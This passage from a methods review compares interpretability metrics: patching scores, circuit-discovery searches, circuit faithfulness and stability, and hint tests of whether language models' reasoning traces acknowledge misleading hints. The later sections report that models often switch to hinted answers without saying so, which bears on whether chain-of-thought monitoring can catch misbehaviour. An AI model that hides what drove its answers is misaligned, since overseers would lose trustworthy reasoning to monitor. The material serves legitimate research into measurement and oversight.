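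Makelov and colleagues then showed that the MLP direction was misleading. Patching the layer's whole activation increased Mary's lead by 8% instead of reducing it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the fractional decrease fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The patch had worked by activating a normally dormant pathway. The logit difference had correctly measured the patch's effect on the output, but that effect was poor evidence that the model normally uses the direction. A researcher using interchange accuracy would have dismissed the direction, but only by luck, since they would also have dismissed a component that does supply half of the lead. Makelov and colleagues found the problem by running further patches, and a change of metric could not have replaced those.

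### When the metric controls the search

In an automated search, the metric influences every step. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues goes through a model's connections and deletes each one whose removal raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold. Each deletion changes the model used to test the next connection, so if a different metric changes one deletion, it can change later ones too.

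Conmy and colleagues compared their algorithm with subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, and head importance scoring, which estimates each component's effect and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They ran all three with KL divergence and again with each task's own metric, which for the name task is logit difference. They measured how well the selected connections matched the hand-traced circuit, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance.

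| Search method, name task | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues' algorithm | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Head importance scoring | 0.789 | 0.836 |

The best method under KL becomes the worst under logit difference. On the year task, the algorithm's score fell from 0.853 to 0.461 when it used a difference in probabilities instead of KL. On the docstring task, the choice of metric hardly mattered, with scores of 0.982 and 0.972. The reversal also depends on how the search removes a connection. When Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt, head importance scoring came first on the name task under both metrics.

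Logit difference did badly here because it is sensitive to negative heads, which is also why it did well for Zhang and Nanda. They counted a large effect in either direction as a detection, so they detected negative heads. The search algorithm, however, keeps a connection only if deleting it makes the score worse. Deleting a negative head raises the logit difference, so the algorithm discards it, and Conmy and colleagues found no threshold at which the algorithm kept the negative heads. Some of the small circuits it produced had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

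An obvious fix is to keep every connection whose deletion substantially changes the logit difference in either direction. Conmy and colleagues tried this on the name task, and the resulting circuit matched the hand-traced one even less well. KL penalizes any departure from the full model's output, including those caused by deleting negative heads. But the search using KL kept these heads only at a very low threshold, where 443 connections remained, some of them involving heads outside the hand-traced circuit.

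Conmy and colleagues caution that hand-traced circuits probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones, so matching one more closely does not prove that a search is better. But the name circuit does not obviously favour KL as a reference, because researchers had evaluated it using logit difference. The search algorithm still recovered it better with KL.

### Exploring and confirming

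Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics and trusting logit difference most when they conflict. This advice applies mainly to exploratory work, where researchers patch one component at a time and most effects are partial, so the ranking of components depends on how the metric scores a partial effect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping a table with a row for each patch and a column for each metric. Agreement across metrics is stronger evidence than any single metric.

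To confirm a proposed circuit, researchers patch everything outside it at once and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda expect a nearly yes-or-no result, so all the metrics should agree. Accuracy is a poor guide in exploratory experiments, but it can be suitable here because the test is whether the circuit gets the answers right.

A short calculation supports this expectation. Suppose every logit from the circuit is within δ of the full model's. The difference between any two logits and the log probability of any token can then each change by at most 2δ, so the KL divergence cannot exceed 2δ. The top answer stays the same whenever its lead in the full model is more than 2δ. A circuit that reproduces all the logits closely must therefore score well on each of these metrics. But a circuit can also match the gap between the "Mary" and "John" logits exactly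 while getting the other logits badly wrong.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to guarantee a bound of this kind using software that proves limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. They apply it to small vision models. Their metric, which they call logit difference, measures the distance between the circuit's logits and the full model's, not the gap between the logits of two answers.

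Their results also show that a circuit can do well on sampled inputs but fail on slightly different ones. They first built circuits that stayed within the tolerance on sampled images, then checked whether each circuit stayed within it for all slightly altered versions of those images. Only 46.5% passed on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 19.2% on MNIST (handwritten digits). The circuits built with the proof software passed every time and were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find on average, compared with less than a second for the others. A language model circuit may likewise score well on several metrics over a set of test prompts and still fail on similar prompts.

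### Newer work on larger language models

A more recent comparison found almost no difference between metrics. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied refusal steering, in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to make it refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. They patched between steered and unsteered runs on the same text to find the connections through which this steering takes effect.

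Their main metric was the logit difference between the steered run's preferred next token and the unsteered run's, measured at each point in the response where the two tokens differ. As a check, they repeated the search with a *directional KL divergence*, KL(unsteered ‖ patched) − KL(steered ‖ patched), which rises as the patched output moves from the unsteered output towards the steered one.

On Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, the circuits found with each metric recovered similar shares of the steering effect. Restricting the directional KL to token positions where steering noticeably changed the output gave slightly better circuits. A much stricter cut-off gave slightly worse ones, possibly because it left only 2,423 of 153,896 positions.

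This agreement is less surprising than it looks, because directional KL is itself a kind of logit difference. Writing out the two KL terms and cancelling what they share leaves

directional KL = constant + the sum over tokens *t* of [P_steered(*t*) − P_unsteered(*t*)] × logit_patched(*t*).

The denominators that turn logits into probabilities cancel because both sets of probabilities add up to one. If steering moves all the probability from "Sorry" to "Sure", the sum equals the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry". Otherwise, it is a weighted version of the same comparison over more tokens. Neither ordinary KL nor probability has this property, so the result provides little evidence about how either metric would have performed.

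The check is also limited because Cheng and colleagues used logit difference to measure how much of the steering effect each circuit recovers, even for the directional KL circuits. Two circuits can also recover similar shares of the effect while containing different connections. The result supports their practical decision to keep using logit difference, but not a general claim that the metric doesn't matter.

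KL divergence can also cause numerical problems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports such problems and uses a difference in probabilities instead. In general, KL becomes infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to a token that has a nonzero probability in the first. Softmax, the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities, never produces an exact zero, but a computer can round a very small probability down to zero. In a common 16-bit number format, this happens to a token whose logit is more than about 17 below the highest. Calculating log probabilities directly from the logits usually avoids the problem.

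Wu and colleagues kept their metric fixed and varied the prompts, which changed the circuits far more than changing the metric did in most of the comparisons above. They tested whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject in sentences that begin "The book on the table" or "The books on the table", using several sentence templates. The resulting circuits fell into two groups according to the template. They overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. If two papers use different metrics and also different prompts, their circuits may differ because of the prompts alone.

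## Scores for how well a circuit explains a model

Once researchers have a proposed circuit, they want to know how much of the model's behaviour it explains. *Circuit faithfulness* is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task. (Reasoning faithfulness, which concerns a model's written reasoning, is a separate topic.) The usual score is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains when researchers disable everything outside the circuit:

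faithfulness = average logit difference of the circuit ÷ average logit difference of the full model.

At a score of 100%, the circuit favours the correct answer over the chosen wrong one as strongly as the full model does, on average. Below 0%, it favours the wrong answer. Above 100%, it favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, which is also a mismatch.

### Where the 87% comes from

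The best-known score is for the hand-traced circuit for the "Mary" and "John" task in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified 26 attention heads and the token positions at which each matters. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

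They disabled the other heads by *mean ablation*, which replaces a head's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. These prompts had the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. The average preserves what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes information about which name it should be. They also tried setting activations to zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average value.

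Wang and colleagues knew that a high score does not prove that a circuit is complete. If a model contains two identical circuits and either can produce the answer alone, each scores 100%, although the model uses both. GPT-2 small has a similar redundancy. Disabling all the main name-copying heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the negative heads was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit.

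They therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked that the two still behaved alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but the simpler circuit did not. When they searched for the most damaging sets, however, some opened a gap of up to 3.09 logits between the 26-head circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original 3.56.

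### The same circuit under other procedures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the name circuit, varying three choices:

- Nodes or edges: a *node* is a component, such as an attention head, and an *edge* is a connection between two components. Disabling a node changes what every later component receives from it, while disabling an edge changes what only one of them receives. Disabling edges gave substantially higher scores.
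- Mean or resampled values: instead of an average, researchers can insert the activation from a single reference prompt. This lowered the scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Token positions: researchers can test each head only at the positions listed in the circuit, or ignore positions altogether. Ignoring them consistently lowered the scores.

Some combinations moved the published 87% above 100%, and others moved it below 0%. Disabling edges at specific token positions gave a median score well over 100%. This result is the most awkward because the procedure matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues most closely, since they had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions.

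The score also depended on less obvious details. It rose steadily with the number of reference prompts in the average, and it was higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary... John") than when it came second.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One helps the model Pythia-2.8B recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the level of random guessing. Resampling inserts activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. These activations favour a wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit. The result shows how much the inserted values can affect a score. It does not refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they only wanted to locate where recall happens.

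### The order of averaging

As with normalised patching effects, the score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. The circuit's average is 1.5 and the model's is 2.25, so the ratio of averages is 67%, and the circuit appears to miss a third of the behaviour. But the circuit recovers 50% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, so the average of ratios is 125%, and the circuit appears to overshoot by a quarter.

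The ratio of averages weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so the first prompt counts eight times as much as the second. Wang and colleagues used this method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages when they averaged the ratios instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses the ratio of averages, but first subtracts the result for a model with every component ablated, so 0% means no better than an empty circuit.

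Neither calculation shows that the circuit was off by a factor of two on both prompts, in opposite directions. If its logit differences had been 4.5 and 0, the ratio of averages would have been exactly 100%, even though the circuit would have had no preference for the correct answer on the second prompt.

Errors of this kind occur in practice. For the name circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. These extreme scores can arise when the full model has almost no preference between the names, because dividing by a preference near zero inflates the result, as in the arithmetic experiment on GPT-J. The spread among ordinary prompts is harder to dismiss, because it means an average near 100% partly reflects errors cancelling out. Miller and colleagues recommend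 reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### Models whose true circuit is known

Nobody knows the correct circuit for a trained model, so it is hard to say which procedure gives the right score. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers built with Tracr. This tool compiles a short program directly into a model's weights, so every step of the computation is known in advance.

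One of these models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges runs from the input to an attention head, and the head uses it only to learn the position of each letter. Whether this edge belongs in the circuit depends on how researchers disable it:

- Setting its value to zero destroys the position information, and the model fails. The edge is part of the circuit.
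- Resampling replaces its value with the one from another string. The third letter is in third place in every string, so the position information survives and the model still works. The edge is not part of the circuit.

Both answers are correct. Which one to use depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, and the program itself does not determine that.

This ambiguity had already affected a published comparison. Conmy and colleagues also ran their comparison of three search methods on two of these compiled models, and none fully recovered the true circuit. They defined the true circuit by setting values to zero, but the search methods used resampling or an approximation to it. Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling, and adapted subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to work on edges, as Conmy and colleagues' algorithm already did. All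 three methods then recovered the true circuit perfectly.

### Whether this undermines circuit claims

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit depends on how researchers disable components and measure the result, as well as on the set of prompts. That could mean that a circuit is an artefact of the procedure, or only that earlier claims about circuits left out these details.

The second reading seems right for the choice of inserted values. Setting activations to zero tests which components are needed to produce a name at all, including those that recognise that a name should come next. Mean ablation over prompts with other names tests which components choose the right name, given that the model will produce one. Stating the procedure makes a researcher's claim more precise, and two researchers who find different circuits may both be correct.

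For other choices, one option is better. Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should disable edges when they test it, and those who list token positions should keep to those positions. The name circuit's median score is well over 100% under those conditions, which is evidence against the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. The variation across prompts also weakens the claim, whichever procedure is correct, because a circuit that explains the behaviour should do so on most individual prompts. The number of reference prompts in an average doesn't correspond to any interesting question about the model. It is an ordinary researcher degree of freedom, and a score that depends on such choices is less trustworthy.

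Some tests are stricter, such as *causal scrubbing*, in which researchers replace an activation with one that should make no difference if their explanation is right. For example, if they claim that a component detects even numbers, they replace its activation on one even number with its activation on another, and the output should stay the same. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models in which most weights are zero, reports early results in which even one condition of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than the mean-ablation test. The paper acknowledges that mean ablation can push a model outside its normal range and remove variation that the model needs, but argues that the loss of faithfulness is not too serious.

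### Rewarding performance or resemblance

Researchers have also used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that some studies look for components that help the model do a task, while others look for every component that affects the task, including those that make performance worse. They consider both goals valid and give each its own metric.

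Both metrics start from the same score, *f*. It is the ratio of averages with the empty circuit's result subtracted, so *f* is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for one that matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues measure *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot it against *k*, the proportion of edges kept. The metrics are two areas on this graph:

- Integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ *f* d*k*, the area under the curve. Higher is better.
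- Integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − *f*| d*k*, the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1. Zero is best.

Integrating over size removes one arbitrary choice, since researchers no longer have to pick a single size at which to compare methods.

Suppose one method's circuits score 1 at every size and another's score 1.5. The first has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, and the second has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, so the second method is better by CPR and the first is better by CMD. When both metrics are computed on the same circuits, they can rank methods differently only if some circuits score higher than the full model, for example because they leave out negative heads. If no circuit scores above 1, |1 − *f*| equals 1 − *f*, so CMD equals 1 − CPR.

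One method's rank in the benchmark seems to reverse between the two metrics. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, selecting individual neurons ranked first of seven methods on CPR, with a score of 1.87, but sixth on CMD, with 0.33 against a best score of 0.09. However, the two scores are for different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues kept the components with the most positive estimated effects, and for CMD, those with the largest estimated effects in either direction. The main result did not depend on the metric, because the same gradient-based method for scoring edges performed best on average under both.

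*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal. It compares the paper's own search method, JuntaLearner, with an existing one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. When 1 − CMD was added up over the twelve, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and MAttr scored 1.0. Yet MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot.

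Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise both metrics for integrating over circuit size on a linear scale. Half of each score comes from circuits that keep more than half of the model's edges, where almost any method does well, although a circuit is meant to explain behaviour with few components. They propose averaging over a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight, and counting any score above 1 as 1. MAttr won on this metric too, because its scores rose at smaller circuit sizes. The choice of summary metric therefore determines which method looks more faithful, and the new metric did not favour its proposers' own method.

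Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much performance the model lost without the circuit, and JuntaLearner did better than MAttr under all three summaries. They attribute the difference to training. MAttr learns by disabling everything outside a circuit, as faithfulness tests do, while JuntaLearner learns by disabling the circuit itself. They recommend reporting both kinds of test, with several summaries of each.

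Capping scores hides how far a circuit overshoots. For a similar reason, the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) keeps negative scores rather than raising them to zero. A negative score means that an intervention left the model doing worse than it did on the corrupted prompt.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Circuits with few edges in common can have equally good faithfulness scores, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls *strong non-uniqueness*. So if two studies find different circuits for the same task, faithfulness scores cannot show whether the model uses two mechanisms or the search picked arbitrarily among equally good circuits.

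Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much circuits vary when the data change slightly in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first released in 2025). They created 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and used each dataset to find a circuit. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index across three models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

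Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Small fluctuations in these scores can change which edges rank highest, so a search that keeps only those edges can find a different circuit.

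The search settings mattered even more. On the task of completing a year with a later one, two settings of the same method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of prompts, 19% and 20%. Low overlap on the name task is less informative, because most of those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts and so explained little of its behavior.

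Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under bootstrapping is above 0.8. They add that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally correct, since limited data or poor approximations could cause some of it.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether differences between circuits affect what the circuits do. The models' task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, so that "A B C D ... A B C" should continue with "D". The researchers kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three independent datasets for each, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

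The circuits looked specialised when compared by their edges alone. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the core of edges found in all five conditions. If the edges found only for rare words served a mechanism specific to those words, for example, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other bands was 81–97% of the benefit to the edges' own band. A broader core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions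 recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest.

A test that could not detect different mechanisms would have given the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a control. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, they confirmed that the two rules used different components. The overlap between circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 for the same rule and 0.211 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms.

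The circuits in the main experiment were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits extracted from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits extracted from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, as the circuits for rarer words contained more edges. Edges also had a small advantage of 1.6–2.9 points when used on their own band. This advantage vanished when the researchers set activations to zero instead of resampling them, but zeroing reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, leaving little room for any advantage to appear. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, most of the benefit also carried over between bands.

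These results also depended on whether the circuit was scored by nodes or by edges. Many studies keep all of a node's outgoing edges if the search selected at least one of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the core of edges found in all five conditions this way, its accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected edges. In the largest model, this method would have made the core look nearly complete, even though the selected edges alone recover only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

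## Rescoring the same reasoning traces for faithfulness

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can check this text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour, but the check is reliable only if the text reflects what determined the answer. *Reasoning faithfulness* is the extent to which it does, and is a separate property from circuit faithfulness. Because nobody can directly observe what determined an answer, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it.

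### The hint test

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, describe the usual procedure, which has two steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a misleading hint, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
2. Give the reasoning from each of these cases to a judge, which decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

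The faithfulness rate is the share of traces with a switch to the hinted option that the judge accepts as acknowledging the hint's influence. Some of these traces may have no influence to acknowledge, because models also switch answers for unrelated reasons. Chua and Evans found that this happened 1–5% of the time, compared with 10–30% for switches to the hinted option. The rate also depends on what counts as acknowledgement. Their judge accepted a trace only if it described the hint's effect on the answer, and repeating the hint was not enough.

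### Three scores for 10,276 traces

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored one set of traces in three ways. The traces came from 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and covered 498 questions and five kinds of hint. In all 10,276 cases, the model had switched to the hinted wrong answer. The three scorers were:

- Phrase patterns: software searches for wording such as "professor suggested", much as some studies count refusals. It rated 74.4% of traces faithful.
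- Patterns plus panel: a trace with a matching phrase counts as faithful, and three language models vote on the rest. This gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4: this Anthropic model judges every trace. It rated 69.7% faithful.

The phrase-pattern figure is doubtful. Young also breaks it down by hint type, and those rates average about 82% when weighted by the number of traces, while the rates for the 12 models average about 74%. Both breakdowns cover the same traces, so at least one must be wrong. The other two scorers' rates are consistent across both breakdowns, so it is safer to compare only those two.

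| Hint | Traces | Patterns plus panel | Sonnet 4 | Kappa | Only patterns plus panel say faithful | Only Sonnet says faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (a professor's opinion) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata (an answer key in the question's data) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 | 151 | 297 |
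| Grader (the answer the grading system expects) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 313 | 230 |
| Unethical (an answer key obtained without permission) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 | 432 | 141 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 | 2,046 | 722 |

### Kappa and McNemar's test

Two scorers that both accept most traces will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

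Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the sycophancy hints, the two scorers gave the same verdict on 56.5% of traces. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "faithful" on 0.973 × 0.539 = 52.4% of traces and "unfaithful" on 0.027 × 0.461 = 1.2%, or 53.7% in total (after rounding). Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

The low kappa reflects Sonnet's much stricter standard rather than a lack of relationship between the verdicts. The other scorer accepted all but 2 of the 1,097 sycophancy traces that Sonnet accepted. But it accepted 97.3% of traces overall, while Sonnet accepted 53.9%. With rates that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064, however closely the verdicts were related.

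*McNemar's test* asks whether one scorer is more lenient than the other. It uses only the traces on which they disagree. If *b* traces pass only the first scorer and *c* pass only the second, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*).

If two scorers are equally lenient, their disagreements should split about evenly, and McNemar's statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. For the sycophancy hints, the 885 disagreements split 883 to 2, so the statistic is (883 − 2)² ÷ 885 = 877.

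For the grader hints, the test statistic is 12.7, which is also statistically significant, although the two rates differ by only 2.9 points. The test assumes that traces are independent, but these come from asking 12 models the same 498 questions. That hardly matters for a value of 877, but it makes the grader result less secure. The scorers gave opposite verdicts on 543 grader traces, or 19%, and the rates are close only because most of these disagreements cancelled out in the totals. A researcher who wanted to read the unfaithful traces would get a substantially different set from each scorer.

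### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young gives the example of a trace in which the model mentions the professor's suggestion of B and then writes that careful analysis also leads to B. The phrase patterns match the mention of the professor, so the trace counts as faithful. Under Sonnet's instructions, the hint must be "load-bearing", meaning a reason for the answer, and a hint that the model goes on to verify independently does not qualify, so Sonnet counts the same trace as unfaithful. Young concludes that the scorers measure two different things, mentioning a hint and depending on it.

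Either construct can be the right one. A developer who wants to know whether a suspicious instruction influenced a model may only need the trace to mention it, because that is enough to prompt an investigation. But the trace in the example is misleading as an explanation of the answer, because the model chose a different option when the hint was absent. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. A trace could contain enough information for that without being a complete account of the decision.

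The difference in construct probably explains most of the sycophancy gap, but the scorers also differed in other ways. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study of the same traces, the panel and Sonnet received the same instructions but different amounts of text. The panel received up to 4,000 characters of each trace, while Sonnet received up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end. Sonnet could therefore receive an acknowledgement late in a long trace that the panel did not. This may be one reason Sonnet scored metadata hints more leniently. Another is that it accepted vague references, such as "expected format", which contain none of the listed phrases.

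Which text is scored matters even more. *Lie to Me* also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for hint-related keywords, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing in their answers what they acknowledge in their reasoning. But the instructions told the models to give the final answer as a single letter, so a model that followed them could not acknowledge a hint there.

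### Which model looks most faithful

Changing the scorer also reorders the models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under patterns plus panel, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. AI2's OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67, but with only 12 models its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings on these data as "stable", which overstates their agreement, although both scorers rank Seed-1.6-Flash last.

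Qwen's rank also depends on how the rates are averaged. The overall rate weights each trace equally, so hints that change more answers count for more. If the five hint types are weighted equally, Qwen moves from seventh to third on the same Sonnet verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B drops from second to fifth. Sonnet accepted 96.4% of Qwen's traces for grader hints but 24.2% for sycophancy hints, so any single figure for Qwen mostly reflects the mix of hints.

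### Four figures for DeepSeek-R1

In the best-known result from the hint test, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges the hints that change its answer only 39% of the time. In Young's data, the model's rate is 94.8% when scored by patterns plus panel and 74.8% when scored by Sonnet. Chua and Evans found 59% for the professor hint.

The gap between 94.8% and 74.8% comes entirely from the scoring, because both figures describe the same traces. The comparison with 39% also involves different hints, possibly a different version of the model, and a judge with different criteria. Young's hints are more explicit, which may make them easier for a model to notice and mention. For example, the professor hint adds that the question has a well-established answer, and the grader hint is a plain sentence, whereas Chen and colleagues used computer code.

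The acknowledgment rate can vary greatly with the hint, even when the procedure stays the same. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor hint 59% of the time, a black square marking the hinted option 25% of the time, and a false record of its own earlier answer 6% of the time. An average over several hints therefore depends heavily on which ones the researcher includes. Young's results show that the 39% is not a fixed property of the model, though they do not refute it.

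### Testing whether the reasoning affects the answer

Other metrics ignore what a trace mentions and test whether it influences the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took traces that had failed the hint test and scored them again with two such metrics:

- Filler tokens: replace the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace counts as faithful.
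- Unlearning: train the model to forget one reasoning step, then ask for an answer without any reasoning. If forgetting any of the steps changes that answer, the trace counts as faithful.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, produced 68 reasoning traces that failed the hint test after a professor hint. Under the filler-token test, 12 of the 68 (18%) counted as faithful, compared with 47 of 56 (84%) under the unlearning test.

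The two metrics give different results partly because of how they are defined. Unlearning applies only if the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, which is close to the condition for failing the filler-token test. Unlearning is also lenient, because a trace passes if even one step influences the answer, so a trace with many steps has more chances to pass.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many traces that don't mention the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They also took reasoning that was influenced by a hint but never mentioned it, and pasted it into a prompt without the hint. In most settings, this raised the probability of the hinted answer, which is good evidence that such reasoning can affect the answer. But a model could follow the hint, invent an argument for the hinted answer, and then rely on that argument. The reasoning would then influence the answer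 while still concealing the hint's role, and the hint test is meant to detect that concealment.

### Outside evidence for choosing a metric

As in the patching experiments, rescoring saved outputs isolates the effect of the metric but cannot show which metric is right. Young had no human labels to use as outside evidence on that question. Rescoring also cannot correct flaws in the traces themselves, such as answers that switched by chance.

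Zaman and Srivastava checked the judge they used for the hint test against their own hand labels for 100 traces. The judge's labels matched theirs on 80, but labelling every trace "no acknowledgement" would have matched on about 84, because they had found an acknowledgement in only about 16. The judge correctly identified 5 of those and wrongly flagged 9 others, giving a kappa of about 0.22. They also repeated their main analysis on traces that contained no hint-related words, and the conclusions held.

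Human labels do not settle whether to measure mention or dependence, since the labellers need a definition too. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, instead checked their metrics on two models whose relative faithfulness they treated as known. Their metrics test whether the information that determines the answer passes through the reasoning or goes straight from the prompt to the answer. They include:

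- Entropy: how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading only the reasoning. Lower is better.
- KL divergence: how far the answer probabilities move when the model can no longer see its reasoning. Higher should be better, because it suggests that the model needed the reasoning.
- Gradient share: how much of the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the text comes from the reasoning. Higher is better.

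Four judge models classified Qwen3-8B as acknowledging the hint in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient metrics, but it scored as less faithful on the KL metric, by a statistically significant margin.

One possible reason is that the prompt still contains the hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a probability of 90% with its reasoning and 80% without it. If the other options are grouped together, the KL divergence is only 0.04, even if the reasoning openly credits the hint. If the probability without reasoning were 30%, the divergence would be 0.79. The metric measures whether the model could have reached the answer without its reasoning, not whether the reasoning is honest about the hint.

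Jia and colleagues also report that a related metric, which hides the prompt instead of the reasoning, becomes unreliable when the model is almost certain of its answer, so they rely mainly on the gradient metrics. But their check involves only one pair of models, and a metric unrelated to faithfulness would order two models correctly half the time. The reference ordering also comes from judges applying the hint test, so the disputes over what that test measures apply to the ordering too. The gradient share may also favor longer reasoning, because it adds up sensitivity over all the reasoning tokens.

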